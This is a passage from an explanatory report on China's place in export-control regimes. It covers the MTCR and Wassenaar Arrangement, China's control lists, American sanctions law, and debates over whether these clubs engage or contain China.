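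Earlier entrants had found that membership brought less than they expected. Brazil joined hoping to get technology to modernise its failure-prone space programme, but the United States pressed it to cut back its work on launch rockets. Russia and Ukraine were partners with Boeing in Sea Launch, a satellite-launch venture for which Ukraine supplied the rockets and Russia the upper-stage engines. In 1998 the State Department suspended the project for about two months and fined Boeing $10 million for allegedly breaking export rules in its dealings with these two partners, both MTCR members. Zaborsky concluded that Washington trusted some members less than others, and he expected China to be among the less trusted.

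Argentina fared better, and Sersale di Cerisano said the country was working with NASA on a satellite built with Argentine technology. But Argentina had no launch rockets of its own and had moved its space programme from the air force to a civilian agency, and China was unlikely to accept similar terms.

### Zaborsky's argument for admission

In October 2004 Zaborsky, then a researcher at the University of Georgia, argued that the MTCR should admit China because China was the kind of country it was created to restrain. Other candidates, such as Malta and Cyprus, exported no missiles and posed little risk. He thought that excluding an active exporter would encourage it to keep selling, while membership would strengthen the reforms China had begun and make them harder to abandon. He also pointed out that the members had waived their standards before and that admission had become a matter of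 political and commercial bargaining.

He also answered the objection that admission would give up leverage. American sanctions had achieved little, he argued, because most of the Chinese firms they hit did no business with American partners. Joint space projects with the United States would give those firms something to lose. The United States would also learn more about how the military and civilian sides of China's rocket industry worked together. Sersale di Cerisano agreed that having China in was much better than keeping it out.

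Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project, which tracks weapons proliferation, agreed with Zaborsky that satellite launches were a source of leverage but drew the opposite conclusion. In the Wisconsin Project's 1998 *Testimony*, he told Congress that a launch contract was among the most lucrative things a Chinese aerospace company could get from the United States. By shielding such contracts from sanctions, he said, the Clinton administration had left companies free to sell missile technology to Iran or Pakistan without risking their best source of revenue. He and Zaborsky disagreed over whether Washington would cut off a profitable joint project after a violation. Milhollin had reason to doubt it, because the administration had hesitated to impose sanctions over Chinese component sales for fear of upsetting what it saw as an improving record, according to Diamond.

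Other critics expected China to keep to the letter of the rules and look for loopholes. They pointed to the reactor deal with Pakistan that China announced three weeks before joining the NSG. Zaborsky agreed that this expectation was reasonable, and that members might not trust China enough to share sensitive information with it. He went further in late 2005, writing that China's export record did not yet justify membership. He still called its exclusion counterproductive, and noted that sixteen months of Chinese membership in the NSG had given the other members no reason to regret admitting it. He now wanted both sides to prepare for admission. China could announce penalties against companies that broke its rules, and the United States could help equip and train Chinese customs officers.

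Later events do not clearly favour either side. *The Hague Code of Conduct and China* (Bondaz, Liu and Maitre, 2021) lists known and alleged Chinese missile transfers from 1987 to 2020. Sales of complete ballistic missiles were rare and mostly came before 1994. Most of the direct transfers reported after that stayed within the MTCR's formal limits, but components and technology continued to reach countries such as Iran, North Korea and Pakistan. Exclusion did not stop this trade, and no one can know whether membership would have. In Spector's account, American officials said in 2018, much as they had in 2005, that China was committed to controls but could not enforce them across so much commerce.

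Bondaz and colleagues also found that the refusal had made Chinese experts more cynical about the regime. Between 2006 and 2013, several Chinese academics still argued for stronger export controls, partly to win international acceptance. But in 2012 Ren Yuanzhe of China Foreign Affairs University wrote that the MTCR mainly served Western countries, especially the United States. India was admitted in 2016 without having to give up its long-range missiles, which must have strengthened that impression. Supporters of the refusal would reply that the other nuclear powers in the regime had also kept their long-range missiles, and that the objection to China was about its exports.

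### Where the application stands in 2026

The members have neither accepted nor formally rejected China's application. NTI's profile of the regime, which it stopped updating on 6 April 2026, still listed the application as under review. China has not announced a withdrawal, but it has said little about joining. In 2011 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a short account of the MTCR that mentioned dialogue but not the application. Fu Cong, the head of the ministry's arms control department, met the regime's chair in October 2019, and in 2021 the government said its five rounds of dialogue had covered accession.

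Some American analysts would like to revive the idea. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation has suggested accession talks as a first step towards wider arms control with China, and the Arms Control Association has listed China among the countries an expanded MTCR might include. Neither government appears to be pressing for it, and relations over missiles were poor in the summer of 2026. In August the United States and other countries criticised recent missile testing in the Pacific, apparently meaning China's launch of a submarine-based missile in July. They also called for states to follow the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary agreement on announcing launches in advance. A Chinese spokesman, Guo Jiakun, accused them of hypocrisy and of abusing arms control mechanisms, according to Xinhua's *China urges relevant countries to stop abusing multilateral arms control mechanisms*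 (2026).

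## The case that China can follow the rules without a seat

The MTCR has left China's application undecided for more than twenty years, yet since 2002 Chinese companies have needed a licence to export most of the goods on the MTCR's control list. The regimes publish their lists and guidelines, and any government can write them into its own law. Supporters of this route argue that a club can therefore shape a country's export law without making that country a member. If they are right, the dispute over China's membership matters less than whether Chinese officials refuse the sales that a member's officials would refuse.

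The regimes' members encourage non-members to follow their rules. The *Public Statement from the Plenary Meeting of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (2014) calls the MTCR's guidelines and lists an "international benchmark" and notes that non-members increasingly follow them. Spector points out that the UN Security Council also uses the MTCR list to define which missile goods its embargoes on Iran and North Korea cover. China could have vetoed those embargoes but let them pass, so in these two cases it accepted as binding a list it had no vote on.

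China also seems to adopt precise rules more easily. In *Chasing the Dragon*, a RAND Corporation study, Medeiros (2005) found that the more specific a treaty was about export controls, the more readily China issued explicit regulations to match. The regimes are not treaties, but their lists are very specific.

### How a state adheres

A state that wants to adhere to the MTCR first writes the guidelines and the control list into national law. It then sends a letter to France, the regime's point of contact, stating that these controls exist and committing politically to control every item on the list and adopt all later changes. When the members created this procedure in 2014, they asked only for the commitment. By 2019 they also asked the state to confirm that it had established its controls, according to WorldECR's *Ringing the changes*.

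No member can block an adherent. Næss (2015), in *Statement by the MTCR Chair*, explained that adherence is unilateral, requires no decision by the regime and takes effect when the country's letter arrives. He added that it has no relationship to membership, so adhering does not advance a country's bid to join. A presentation by one member's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade lists modest benefits for adherents: access to some meetings, copies of presentations and briefings from the chair.

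The four states that have completed the process, Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia, all wanted full membership in 2006 but were not invited, according to *Chinese Missile Technology Control* (Rasmussen 2007). So far, only states that had failed to get a seat have used the formal category.

China could do the same by sending a letter, but it has not. One likely reason is that it would have to promise to adopt later changes, which would commit it to decisions made in its absence. In 2000 a Chinese embassy spokesman, Zhang Yuanyuan, said there was no "rush" to join the MTCR and pointed out that its founders had drawn it up without China. The members also welcome states that apply only part of the list, and China can do that without promising to adopt future changes.

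### Relief from American sanctions

The largest reward for adherence comes from the United States. Under U.S. Code's *Transfers of missile equipment or technology by foreign persons*, the president must impose sanctions on a foreign company that knowingly sells MTCR-listed goods for missiles in a country that is not an "MTCR adherent", unless he waives them. The penalty depends on the goods:

| What the company sold | Sanction |
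|---|---|
| Category II items | Two years without US government missile contracts or licences for missile technology |
| Category I items | At least two years without any US government contracts or any licences for items on the US Munitions List |
| Either, if the sale contributed substantially to a missile programme | A ban on imports from the company for at least two years, in addition to the above |

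These sanctions do not apply to a sale that an adherent's own laws authorise, unless the seller got the authorisation by fraud. In effect, the United States accepts the adherent's licensing decision in place of its own.

But American law defines an adherent differently from the MTCR. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority relating to MTCR adherents*, the term covers members of the regime and states that apply its standards under an international understanding to which the United States is a party, so a letter to the regime is not enough. Congress narrowed the definition further in 1999. A state that reaches an understanding with the United States after 1 January 2000 must either promise specifically not to supply missile programmes in non-adherent countries or accept that the United States may still impose sanctions.

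An exemption would benefit China more than most countries. For non-market economies outside the former Warsaw Pact, the law treats all government activities related to missile technology or affecting electronics, space systems and military aircraft as one "person". Sanctions over a single sale could therefore reach a large part of Chinese state industry.

Israel shows how the exemption can work. It promised the United States that it would follow the MTCR guidelines, and Spector reports that this pledge exempts it from potential sanctions. Israel has never joined the regime and is not on the MTCR's list of formal adherents. It kept its missiles, and some American restrictions on technology for its missile programme remained in force.

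India made a similar promise as part of a larger bargain. In July 2005 the United States agreed to provide civilian nuclear assistance, and India agreed to align its dual-use lists with those of the MTCR and the NSG, according to Srivastava. India joined the MTCR only eleven years later. Both countries adopted regime rules without a seat and were rewarded by Washington rather than by the regime.

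China has made several such promises to the United States, but they have produced less. In February 1992 it pledged to follow the original MTCR guidelines of 1987, and in October 1994 it agreed in a joint statement to adhere to the regime, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Assessing Chinese Nonproliferation Policy*. It was unclear whether these pledges included the control list. The Congressional Research Service (2002) noted one interpretation that they covered only the guidelines, but also cited a State Department statement that China had agreed to both. This matters because without the list, companies would not know when they must apply for an export license, even if officials followed the guidelines when judging applications.

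The pledge of 21 November 2000 was more exact. China promised not to help any country develop ballistic missiles that reached the MTCR's threshold, though the statement did not name the regime. It also promised to publish a list of controlled items. Less than an hour later, the State Department announced that it would waive sanctions for past Chinese help to missile programmes in Pakistan and Iran, and would again consider applications to launch American satellites on Chinese rockets (Scoblic 2000, *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions*). The waiver covered past conduct, unlike the standing exemption Israel received for its pledge, and the United States resumed sanctions on Chinese companies the following year.

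### The 2002 regulations and the regimes' lists

China published the promised missile list in August 2002 and issued rules on chemical, biological and conventional military exports that autumn. Srivastava compared them with the regimes' lists in 2005. Huang made the same comparison for the British Foreign Office in *Bridging the gap* (2012).

| Regime list | Chinese rules | How closely they matched |
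|---|---|---|
| MTCR | Missile regulations and list, August 2002 | Virtually identical by 2005, and stricter in some fields according to Huang |
| Australia Group, chemical | Regulations and list, October 2002 | Covered all the listed equipment and related technology, plus 20 possible precursors |
| Australia Group, biological | Regulations and list, October 2002, China's first in this field | Identical |
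| Wassenaar, munitions | Arms regulations, October 2002, and list, November 2002 | Most items, in broader and vaguer terms according to Srivastava |
| Wassenaar, dual-use | Regulations of 1998 on 183 technologies, amended in 2002 | Only parts of the core list |

China's export controls matched the clubs' lists most closely for weapons of mass destruction and least closely for Wassenaar. The treaties China had joined against chemical and biological weapons already required it to control related exports. No comparable treaty covered the ordinary industrial technology on Wassenaar's dual-use list. Huang considered such technology the main gap in China's controls in 2012, when Chinese officials told him a new dual-use list would appear by the end of the year.

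Huang disagreed with Srivastava about the munitions list, calling it "almost identical" to Wassenaar's. They may have been measuring different things. The Chinese list has 14 categories, including "military engineering equipment and facilities" and "other products". Wording this broad can cover everything on the Wassenaar list, as Huang found, but companies cannot tell from it whether a particular product needs a licence. Srivastava feared that Chinese firms would exploit this uncertainty. A common standard needs precise entries, so his criticism matters more here.

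The 2002 regulations also covered intangible transfers of technology, such as by email or in conversation. Each set had a catch-all clause that extended controls to unlisted items if exporters knew or should have known that the buyer would use them directly in a weapons programme. Srivastava warned that a 2004 administrative law might prevent officials from blocking a sale on suspicion alone. China also did not recognise brokers in export transactions and had no specific rules for sensitive goods passing through its territory.

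### The 2024 list and the example of gallium

China passed its first general Export Control Law in 2020 and issued detailed regulations on dual-use items on 19 October 2024. It also merged its scattered dual-use lists into one, with about 700 items. SIPRI finds that these changes made the Chinese lists more detailed and brought them closer to those of Wassenaar and the other regimes, partly closing the gap that Huang had described.

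The new list is much shorter than its American and European counterparts. Svetlicinii and Wen call this approach "few but precise" in *China's Export Control of Dual Use Items*. But one entry can include many products, so a shorter list does not necessarily cover less.

The Chinese and Wassenaar lists differ, for example, on gallium, a metal used in semiconductors. Wassenaar lists certain gallium compounds and semiconductor materials, subject to technical thresholds, but not the metal itself. It covers the organo-metallic gallium compounds that chipmakers use to grow thin layers of semiconductor, but only if they are more than 99.999 per cent pure. The controls that China announced in July 2023 cover gallium metal at any purity, as well as compounds such as gallium arsenide.

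Suppose a German factory orders a tonne of ordinary gallium metal. A Chinese supplier must apply to the Ministry of Commerce for a licence and explain who will use the metal and for what. A supplier in a country that controls only what Wassenaar lists could ship the metal without a licence, unless the supplier had reason to suspect a military use covered by its country's catch-all clause.

SIPRI describes the same pattern for other critical minerals. The regimes list some of them above a certain purity, while China controls them more broadly and includes materials that most governments do not regard as dual-use. Graphite is a partial exception. China placed it under temporary control in 2006, and the permanent controls it adopted in 2023 are closer to the regimes' entries because they focus on high-end graphite and exempt ordinary industrial grades.

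China's control list has become more like the regimes' lists in form, but it covers more. This doesn't break the regimes' rules, because their lists are a minimum and members may control more, as the United States does with advanced semiconductors. But according to SIPRI, China has not publicly acknowledged how far its controls now depart from the regimes' lists.

### The gap between law and enforcement

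Companies use a control list to see whether they need a licence, but officials still decide each application. Under the 2002 missile rules, the Ministry of Commerce had 45 days to review an application and could consult the foreign ministry and the military. Srivastava thought the real difference between China and the MTCR's members lay at this stage. Chinese officials took a narrow technical view of which dual-use technologies had military uses, especially when the buyer was in a country such as Iran. Two governments with identical lists could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same sale.

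Outsiders could not tell how often this happened, because China published almost no licensing data, not even how often it used the catch-all clause or how many violations it prosecuted. Medeiros found only two publicly known penalty cases by April 2005, and Huang found four or five by 2012. There were probably so few because officials rarely looked for violations, though it may be that Chinese companies rarely broke the rules. The ministry had no computerised database of past licences or foreign buyers, and its officials seemed unwilling to investigate large state companies. At Dandong, on the North Korean border, customs officers lacked basic equipment for scanning vehicles and large containers.

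American sanctions are another measure, though a rough one. Rasmussen counted 17 times the Bush administration had sanctioned Chinese companies, 30 in all, over missile and chemical weapons transfers. In May 2003, nine months after China issued its missile rules, the administration banned imports from the arms maker NORINCO, worth over $100 million a year, for supplying missile technology to Iran. But the United States also reported and punished some sales of items below the regimes' thresholds, so a few of these companies may have been punished for exports that even perfect enforcement of the MTCR list would not have caught.

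Outsiders also miss much of what members do together. The MTCR's technical experts revise the list, its licensing officers compare how they handle applications, and members hold a separate meeting to exchange information on how missile programmes obtain parts. A non-member has no vote on the revised list and sees it only after the members have agreed. Chinese officials relied heavily on tips about illegal sales, and a non-member gets only the tips that individual governments choose to share.

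### What China gains by copying, and the objection to it

Copying a club's control list helps a government comply with Resolution 1540 and saves it years of technical work. It can also reassure foreign suppliers. Srivastava argued that China needed to protect sensitive technology better to attract investment in advanced industries, and that export controls would help. As a non-member, China can choose which parts of a list to adopt and when.

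These advantages reduce the value of joining. Chinese officials told Huang privately that their arms controls were already more or less in line with international practice, so they had little to gain from joining Wassenaar. Frustration over the MTCR may have influenced this answer, since Huang also found that it had discouraged them from considering another application. Still, their answer is a problem for anyone who hopes to use membership as an incentive.

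The main objection to this view is that export control law can serve purposes other than nonproliferation. A licensing system that can stop a missile sale can also stop a sale of magnets to a car maker, and China has since used its controls to retaliate against other governments. The early rules mainly served nonproliferation, but the stated aims of the 2020 law put national security first and nonproliferation second (Geopolitechs 2024, *China's New Export Control Regulations*). This is partly a change in the order of the aims, because China's nuclear export regulations of the 1990s already mentioned national security.

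Article 49 of the 2024 regulations is stronger evidence. It allows the Ministry of Commerce to apply Chinese controls to certain goods made abroad if they contain specified Chinese items or if their makers used specified Chinese technology. The regulations also forbid Chinese companies to cooperate with inspections by foreign governments unless the ministry approves. This could directly hinder nonproliferation. Before exporting a controlled item, MTCR members may ask the buyer to accept an inspection after delivery, and a Chinese buyer would now need the ministry's permission.

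Supporters of adherence can fairly reply that China did not get these powers from the regimes. It modelled Article 49 on American rules that reach foreign products made with American technology, and its broad mineral controls go well beyond the regimes' lists. China could have adopted both without copying a regime's list. But the objection does weaken any claim that matching lists show shared aims, because a government can control every item the MTCR lists and still grant or refuse licences for reasons unrelated to missiles.

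## The case that these clubs contain China, from the Wassenaar Arrangement

China has copied much from the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists, yet many people in China regard the arrangement as hostile. It replaced CoCom, the Western committee that restricted technology exports to communist states, and they believe it also took over part of CoCom's purpose. In their view, its members use it to keep advanced technology from China, so the members never seriously meant to let China join. A South China Morning Post article of February 2026 reports that the Chinese also find the arrangement humiliating, and that it has spurred their drive for self-reliance in defence technology. Zhao (2013), in *Mapping China's Place in Multilateral Export Control Regimes*, noted that almost all the regimes date from the Cold War, and that China thought ideology had decided who could belong.

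The Chinese government makes a narrower accusation. *China's Views and Recommendations on Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses* (2022), a Ministry of Foreign Affairs submission to the UN Secretary-General, credits Wassenaar and the other regimes with an important role in nonproliferation, but accuses "certain countries" of trying to remodel them into a new CoCom. Critics who call Wassenaar CoCom's heir need different evidence, because they are making a claim about what it has been since 1996, not about what some members want it to become.

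### How CoCom treated China

For part of the Cold War, CoCom's members restricted trade with China more tightly than trade with the Soviet Union. In September 1952, during the Korean War, they set up a separate China Committee to coordinate the embargo. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* says the committee was meant to punish China for fighting in Korea, whereas CoCom's members were preparing for a long technological competition with the Soviet Union. The gap between the two sets of controls, which became known as the "China differential", widened in August 1954, when members relaxed their controls on the Soviet bloc.

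America's allies soon wanted to end the differential between controls on China and controls on the Soviet bloc. A declassified American policy paper, released by the CIA, describes steadily growing pressure after 1954 from Britain, Japan, France and West Germany, mostly on behalf of their exporters. Norway, Denmark and Portugal joined them in arguing on principle that China and the Soviet bloc should face the same criteria. Members dropped the differential in 1957. The United States kept its own total embargo until President Nixon lifted it in April 1971.

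A second differential followed at the end of the 1960s. *Computers for China* (Gong 2025), a history based on archives in several countries, describes how CoCom members halted licensing of 42 items for China while simplifying it for the Soviet Union, hoping to hinder Chinese nuclear testing. Computers caused the sharpest arguments. In October 1968 the American delegation said that no computer on CoCom's list should go to China, because such machines could help China build better warheads and more accurate missiles. Japan told the State Department that it would not accept tighter controls, and Britain proposed relaxing them for civilian machines. In 1972 a Japanese firm suggested that Prime Minister Tanaka Kakuei take computers to Beijing as souvenirs. Tanaka's government liked the idea but could not get CoCom's approval.

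By then the controls were weakening. In January 1972 members agreed to a Japanese proposal to abolish the China Committee, which had not had a separate list to administer since 1958. By March 1975 they had removed 41 of the 42 items from the second differential, leaving only computers. Gong concludes that competition for Chinese customers and bargaining inside CoCom gradually weakened the embargo.

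China therefore has good reason to remember CoCom as aimed at it. But the allies never wanted to restrict China as much as the United States did, and they sold it whatever they could get approved. Under CoCom, the United States could at least block sales it opposed.

### A successor without a veto

CoCom could block sales to China because its members reviewed one another's exports. If a West German company wanted to sell a controlled machine tool to a factory in Shanghai, its government had to submit the sale to the other members, any of which could veto it. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, the German government checks whether the tool is on the control list and decides for itself whether to license the sale. The United States can complain, but it has no vote.

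The change followed the collapse of the Soviet Union. In late 1993 CoCom's members accepted an American proposal to replace it, according to the House Select Committee that investigated technology transfers to China. After CoCom closed, each government applied the old controls at its own discretion until Wassenaar began operating in September 1996. William Reinsch, then under secretary of commerce for export administration, later told senators that in 1993 and 1994 the United States had repeatedly proposed keeping some form of veto, and that its partners had rejected the idea each time.

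Reinsch explained in his prepared testimony, *The Wassenaar Arrangement* (2000), why members have no veto over each other's exports. Europeans thought that only the Soviet military threat had justified a veto. They also expected Washington to use one to impose its own sanctions on countries such as Iran, Cuba, India and Pakistan. The United States also had reason to be wary, because Russia was now a member and could have used a veto to block American arms sales to partners in Asia and the Middle East.

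Wassenaar also lacked the other regimes' general "no undercut" policy, so in 2000 its members could approve a sale that another member had refused. They reported refusals only for the most sensitive dual-use items. American negotiators had tried in 1999 to extend the reporting to all dual-use refusals but failed.

Wassenaar took its first dual-use list from CoCom, whose members had chosen the items to stop the Soviet Union from improving its weapons and high-technology industries. Many of the same governments applied it. But Wassenaar also included Russia, Ukraine and other former members of the Warsaw Pact. Holum, in *Wassenaar Arrangement and the Future of Multilateral Export Controls*, presented this as a break with the past because CoCom's former targets were now members. China was not a member, and anyone who believes that Wassenaar continued CoCom's work can fairly ask why the largest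 communist state stayed outside.

### The Senate hearing of April 2000

On 12 April 2000, the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs questioned Reinsch and John Holum, a senior State Department adviser, about Wassenaar. Fred Thompson, the Republican chairman, opened by saying that the United States and its allies disagreed about how to treat China. Joseph Lieberman, the senior Democrat, said the allies no longer saw any reason to give Washington a veto over their exports.

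Holum told the committee that Wassenaar had no official targets, but that members broadly agreed to be firm with Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. China was not one of those four countries. Reinsch reported that the other members had consistently said China was not a target, and that many of them wanted it to join. The most advanced industrial economies saw China as a market and had told Washington that they would supply it.

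As evidence, he said that in recent years the United States had approved the sale of two five-axis machine tools to China, while other Wassenaar members had approved more than 20. Japan, the Netherlands and Germany had said they would sell China equipment for making semiconductors even if the United States would not. Japan had approved a joint venture for one Chinese chip project while the US government was still debating whether American companies could apply for a licence. American officials had repeatedly asked European governments to refuse such sales, with little success.

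Reinsch was defending an administration that Thompson accused of being lax, so he had some interest in showing that American restraint achieved little when others would sell. But the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, reached the same conclusion two years later in a study Thompson had requested. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that Wassenaar had not affected China's ability to buy chip-making equipment, because the United States was the only member that considered such purchases a concern. Members shared no information about exports of 97 per cent of the listed electronics items. Since 1986 China had reduced its lag behind American chip manufacturing from between seven and ten years to two years or less, largely with imported technology.

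The auditors also found that, in practice, American officials tried to keep China at least two generations of chip technology behind the leading edge, or about three to four years. The departments of Commerce, Defense and State denied that this was the goal of their policy, though Commerce acknowledged applying such a limit to certain exports. Even so, the United States approved most licences to sell chip-making equipment and materials to China.

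In this period it was the United States that wanted to slow China's progress in chips, and Wassenaar gave it little help. The Japanese and European sales broke none of the arrangement's rules, though they would have broken its central rule if it had been a denial regime aimed at China.

American officials did not rule out Chinese membership either. Holum said that China was "certainly not qualified now" but that its membership, under the same constraints as other members, would serve American interests. Reinsch wanted to keep encouraging China to join and described two training sessions on export controls, each a week long, that his department had held for Chinese officials the year before. Thompson thought the idea unrealistic because, he said, a candidate needed adequate export controls, adherence to nonproliferation agreements and a responsible policy towards states such as Iran, and China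 had none of them. Frank Gaffney, the president of the Center for Security Policy, wanted export controls to focus on China and Russia and still regretted the loss of CoCom's veto. His testimony shows that some people in Washington wanted a body like CoCom aimed at China and did not think Wassenaar was one.

### Five rounds of dialogue and a disputed application

China and the arrangement began formal talks four years later, in April 2004, and met again in May 2005, June 2006, December 2007 and November 2008, according to *The Wassenaar Arrangement* (2010), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The ministry describes exchanges about how to control exports of arms and dual-use goods, and does not mention membership. Zhao (2013) counted only the three rounds up to 2006.

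There has been no further round since 2008, but a diplomatic source in Vienna, where the arrangement has its secretariat, told the South China Morning Post that China takes part in regular briefings and that conversations with Chinese officials continue. China has used such contacts to press its own case. *China and Multilateral Export Control Mechanisms* (2024), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says the ministry has urged Wassenaar and the other regimes to keep to technical matters and not to interfere with normal trade.

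Accounts differ on whether China ever tried to join the Wassenaar Arrangement. *Looking In and Looking Out* (Pan, 2018), the fullest study of the question, compares American, Russian and Chinese views of why China is not a member.

| Source | Did China seek membership? |
|---|---|
| Pan | Yes, at various points, but it could not meet the requirements |
| Zhao | It was willing around 2004 and less keen after the mid-2000s |
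| Diplomatic source in the South China Morning Post | It "never actually applied" |
| China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Reports the dialogue but no application |

China most likely explored membership informally, learned that it would probably fail, and never sent a formal request. The Vienna source is anonymous but seems well placed to know whether an application exists. The Chinese government has openly acknowledged its application to the MTCR, so it had no obvious reason to hide another. Pan's "repeated failures" could then refer to discouraging answers during the talks. The MTCR's refusal in October 2004, six months after the first Wassenaar round, would have further discouraged China from applying. A 2015 report by the NGO Saferworld, quoted in the South China Morning Post, described a feeling among Chinese policy elites that China was unlikely to apply to Wassenaar until the MTCR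 had let it in.

Pan examines four main reasons for China's absence. According to the study, China found it harder to qualify because it sold weapons and high-technology goods to countries outside the arrangement and its domestic export control system was still developing. Pan adds that China came to see little benefit in membership as its own industry advanced. Pan also considers the containment argument, that Western powers use Wassenaar to deny China high technology. Overall, Pan finds that China was willing to join but unable to meet the requirements, and that frustration and industrial progress then reduced its interest. Pan nevertheless concludes that the arrangement has been sidetracked from controlling proliferation and would work better with China inside.

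This finding weakens but does not disprove the claim that membership was never open to China, since much of the reason for China's absence was export controls it could have improved. Members have apparently never had to decide on a Chinese application, and under the consensus rule a single government could block one. The Vienna source expected members such as Russia, the United States, South Korea and Japan to hold different views. By 2026, admitting China would also look like a political victory for Beijing, so Washington and Tokyo might oppose it however good China's controls were.

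China's progress may also make it harder for the members to justify controls on goods that Chinese companies can sell. When the members decide whether to list an item, they consider whether buyers can get it from countries outside the arrangement, and China now produces high-power lasers, advanced drones and components for quantum computers.

### The lithography machine ordered in 2018

Controls on chip-making equipment have made the charge that Wassenaar contains China more convincing since 2002. In 2018 the Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), a Chinese chipmaker, ordered an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine from the Dutch company ASML. These machines use very short-wavelength light to print the circuits of the most advanced chips. They were on Wassenaar's dual-use list, so ASML needed a Dutch export licence.

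The United States could not veto the licence, as it could have in CoCom. Instead, it lobbied the Dutch government not to grant the licence, citing security grounds, according to a 2020 Reuters investigation that the South China Morning Post cites. ASML never delivered the machine.

In 2000 the Netherlands had been one of the three countries that told Washington they would sell China chip-making equipment whatever the United States did. Wassenaar's licensing rules had not changed since, and each government still decided for itself. But how hard the United States pressed had changed, and so had the Dutch government's response. The arrangement did not require the Netherlands to refuse SMIC and would not have penalised it for agreeing.

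Wassenaar's list still mattered, though. Until recently, the export controls of America's allies covered only, or almost only, the items on the four regimes' lists, according to Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein in the trade journal WorldECR. Reinsch said in 2000 that when American officials warned an ally about a dangerous shipment, the ally would sometimes agree but reply that it had no legal power to stop unlisted goods. Catch-all clauses were meant to fill this gap. In the ASML case, the members had already listed the machine, so the Dutch government had the legal means to withhold it from a Chinese company, even though the list named no country.

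This is the most persuasive evidence for the view that Wassenaar contains China, though it supports only a limited version of that view. Members can use the list to deny China technology, but around 2000 most of them chose not to.

### The charge of a new CoCom

In its 2022 submission, China's foreign ministry accused certain countries of cutting off technology transfers in fields such as artificial intelligence, semiconductors and aerospace, abusing catch-all clauses to stop trade in unlisted goods, and forming "small cliques" to turn their own restrictions into joint ones. It warned the other members of the regimes to be on "high alert" against attempts to create a new CoCom. The ministry repeated the charge in its *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution "Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses"* (2024), where it claimed that one country had openly said it intended to rebuild CoCom.

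Americans have proposed something like this. On 14 April 2022, ten days before the ministry posted its submission, Kilcrease (2022) recommended to a congressional commission that the United States start negotiating a successor to Wassenaar's dual-use controls with a small group of like-minded allies. The new regime would deal with Russia and "the China challenge". Marks (2023), in a paper for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, called for a new CoCom. Marks argued that American controls would not be enough without those of other countries, because China is far more closely tied to the world economy than the Soviet Union was.

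Neither author was speaking for the US government, so their proposals do not show that Washington had adopted the plan. The proposals also count against the claim that Wassenaar already does CoCom's work, since nobody would need to replace it if it did. Russia belongs to the arrangement and can block changes to its lists, so Wassenaar is poorly suited to any policy aimed at Russia or its partners. The ministry described countries remodelling the existing regimes, but Kilcrease wanted to build a new one with fewer members.

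Wassenaar's defenders reply that its members pledged in its founding documents not to direct it against any state or group of states, and not to impede genuine civilian trade. China's foreign ministry quotes this pledge with approval and uses it to argue that the United States is betraying the arrangement's purpose. China's justice ministry said in 2024 that some of the items China controls, including drones, came from Wassenaar's lists. In 2022 the foreign ministry asked the export control regimes to admit all interested and eligible countries, which suggests it didn't see them only as instruments of containment.

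A pledge proves little about how members behave, however, and the two governments have argued over the scale of the restrictions. The ministry's 2024 paper reports an American claim that export controls affect less than 1 per cent of world trade and that officials refuse only a single-digit percentage of licence applications. The ministry replies that this small share includes the most advanced equipment, which poorer countries need in order to catch up. The ministry has a point, since one lithography machine can matter more to a chipmaker than thousands of ordinary imports. But that is also why governments worried about military uses would want to control such equipment.

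Outside China, SIPRI also warns that export controls aimed at particular states, or adopted for purely strategic ends, may undermine the regimes' legitimacy if many governments adopt them. By that standard, a member that uses Wassenaar's list mainly to hold back China damages the arrangement even if it follows the rules.

A Chinese seat would probably not have prevented this. Russia has been a member since the beginning, but other members cut off its supplies of dual-use goods after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace noted in 2024 that they had to justify the restrictions by means other than the arrangement. Membership would have given China a vote on revisions to the list, but the Dutch government would still have decided whether to license ASML's machine.

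## Whether trade, pressure or changed beliefs moved China

Each view of China's place in the clubs rests on an assumption about why China began to limit its exports. Supporters of engagement think the benefits of membership attracted it. Defenders of exclusion think it acted when the United States withheld something it wanted. People who rely on adherence assume that Chinese officials accepted at least part of the rules' purpose. Critics who see the clubs as containment suspect that China conceded only what it had to.

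Scholars have offered five main explanations: material gain, American pressure, concern for China's image, learning among its arms control officials, and a belief that proliferation now threatened China too. These overlap, since one set of sanctions can cost a company money, embarrass its government and prompt officials to study the rules. But they lead to different predictions about which clubs China would join and which promises it would keep.

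### The argument for American pressure

In *Reluctant Restraint* (2007), a book on Chinese policy from 1980 to 2004, Medeiros argues that American diplomacy had a "significant and enduring role" in China's turn towards nonproliferation. The book grew out of his doctoral thesis, *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (2002), for which he interviewed more than 40 Chinese officials and scholars and more than 30 Americans, including former ambassadors. He also spent ten months in Beijing and drew on Chinese industry newspapers and some documents meant only for internal circulation.

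Medeiros divided the nuclear and missile disputes into periods. For each he recorded what the United States offered or threatened, what China did next, and three conditions inside China: whether its leaders accepted the rule in question, whether the government could enforce it, and whether it clashed with other aims, such as arming Pakistan. He then judged how much the United States had mattered to each Chinese step:

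| American influence | Chinese steps |
|---|---|
| None | Joining the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Made a likely step faster or more thorough | Joining the IAEA and the Zangger Committee; issuing export control regulations |
| Probably decisive | The missile pledges; ending nuclear cooperation with Iran; controlling more chemicals than the convention required |

Medeiros's case is strongest on missiles, because almost nothing other than American pressure was pushing China towards restraint. China's aerospace industry wanted to sell them. Chinese strategists thought strike aircraft could deliver weapons better than missiles could, and they resented a rule that restricted missiles but not American aircraft sales. American pressure is therefore the most likely reason China still made promises about missiles. Medeiros allows a partial exception for Israel, which had its own arms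 trade with China and probably helped stop a sale of M-9 missiles to Syria.

### Sanctions, waivers and pledges

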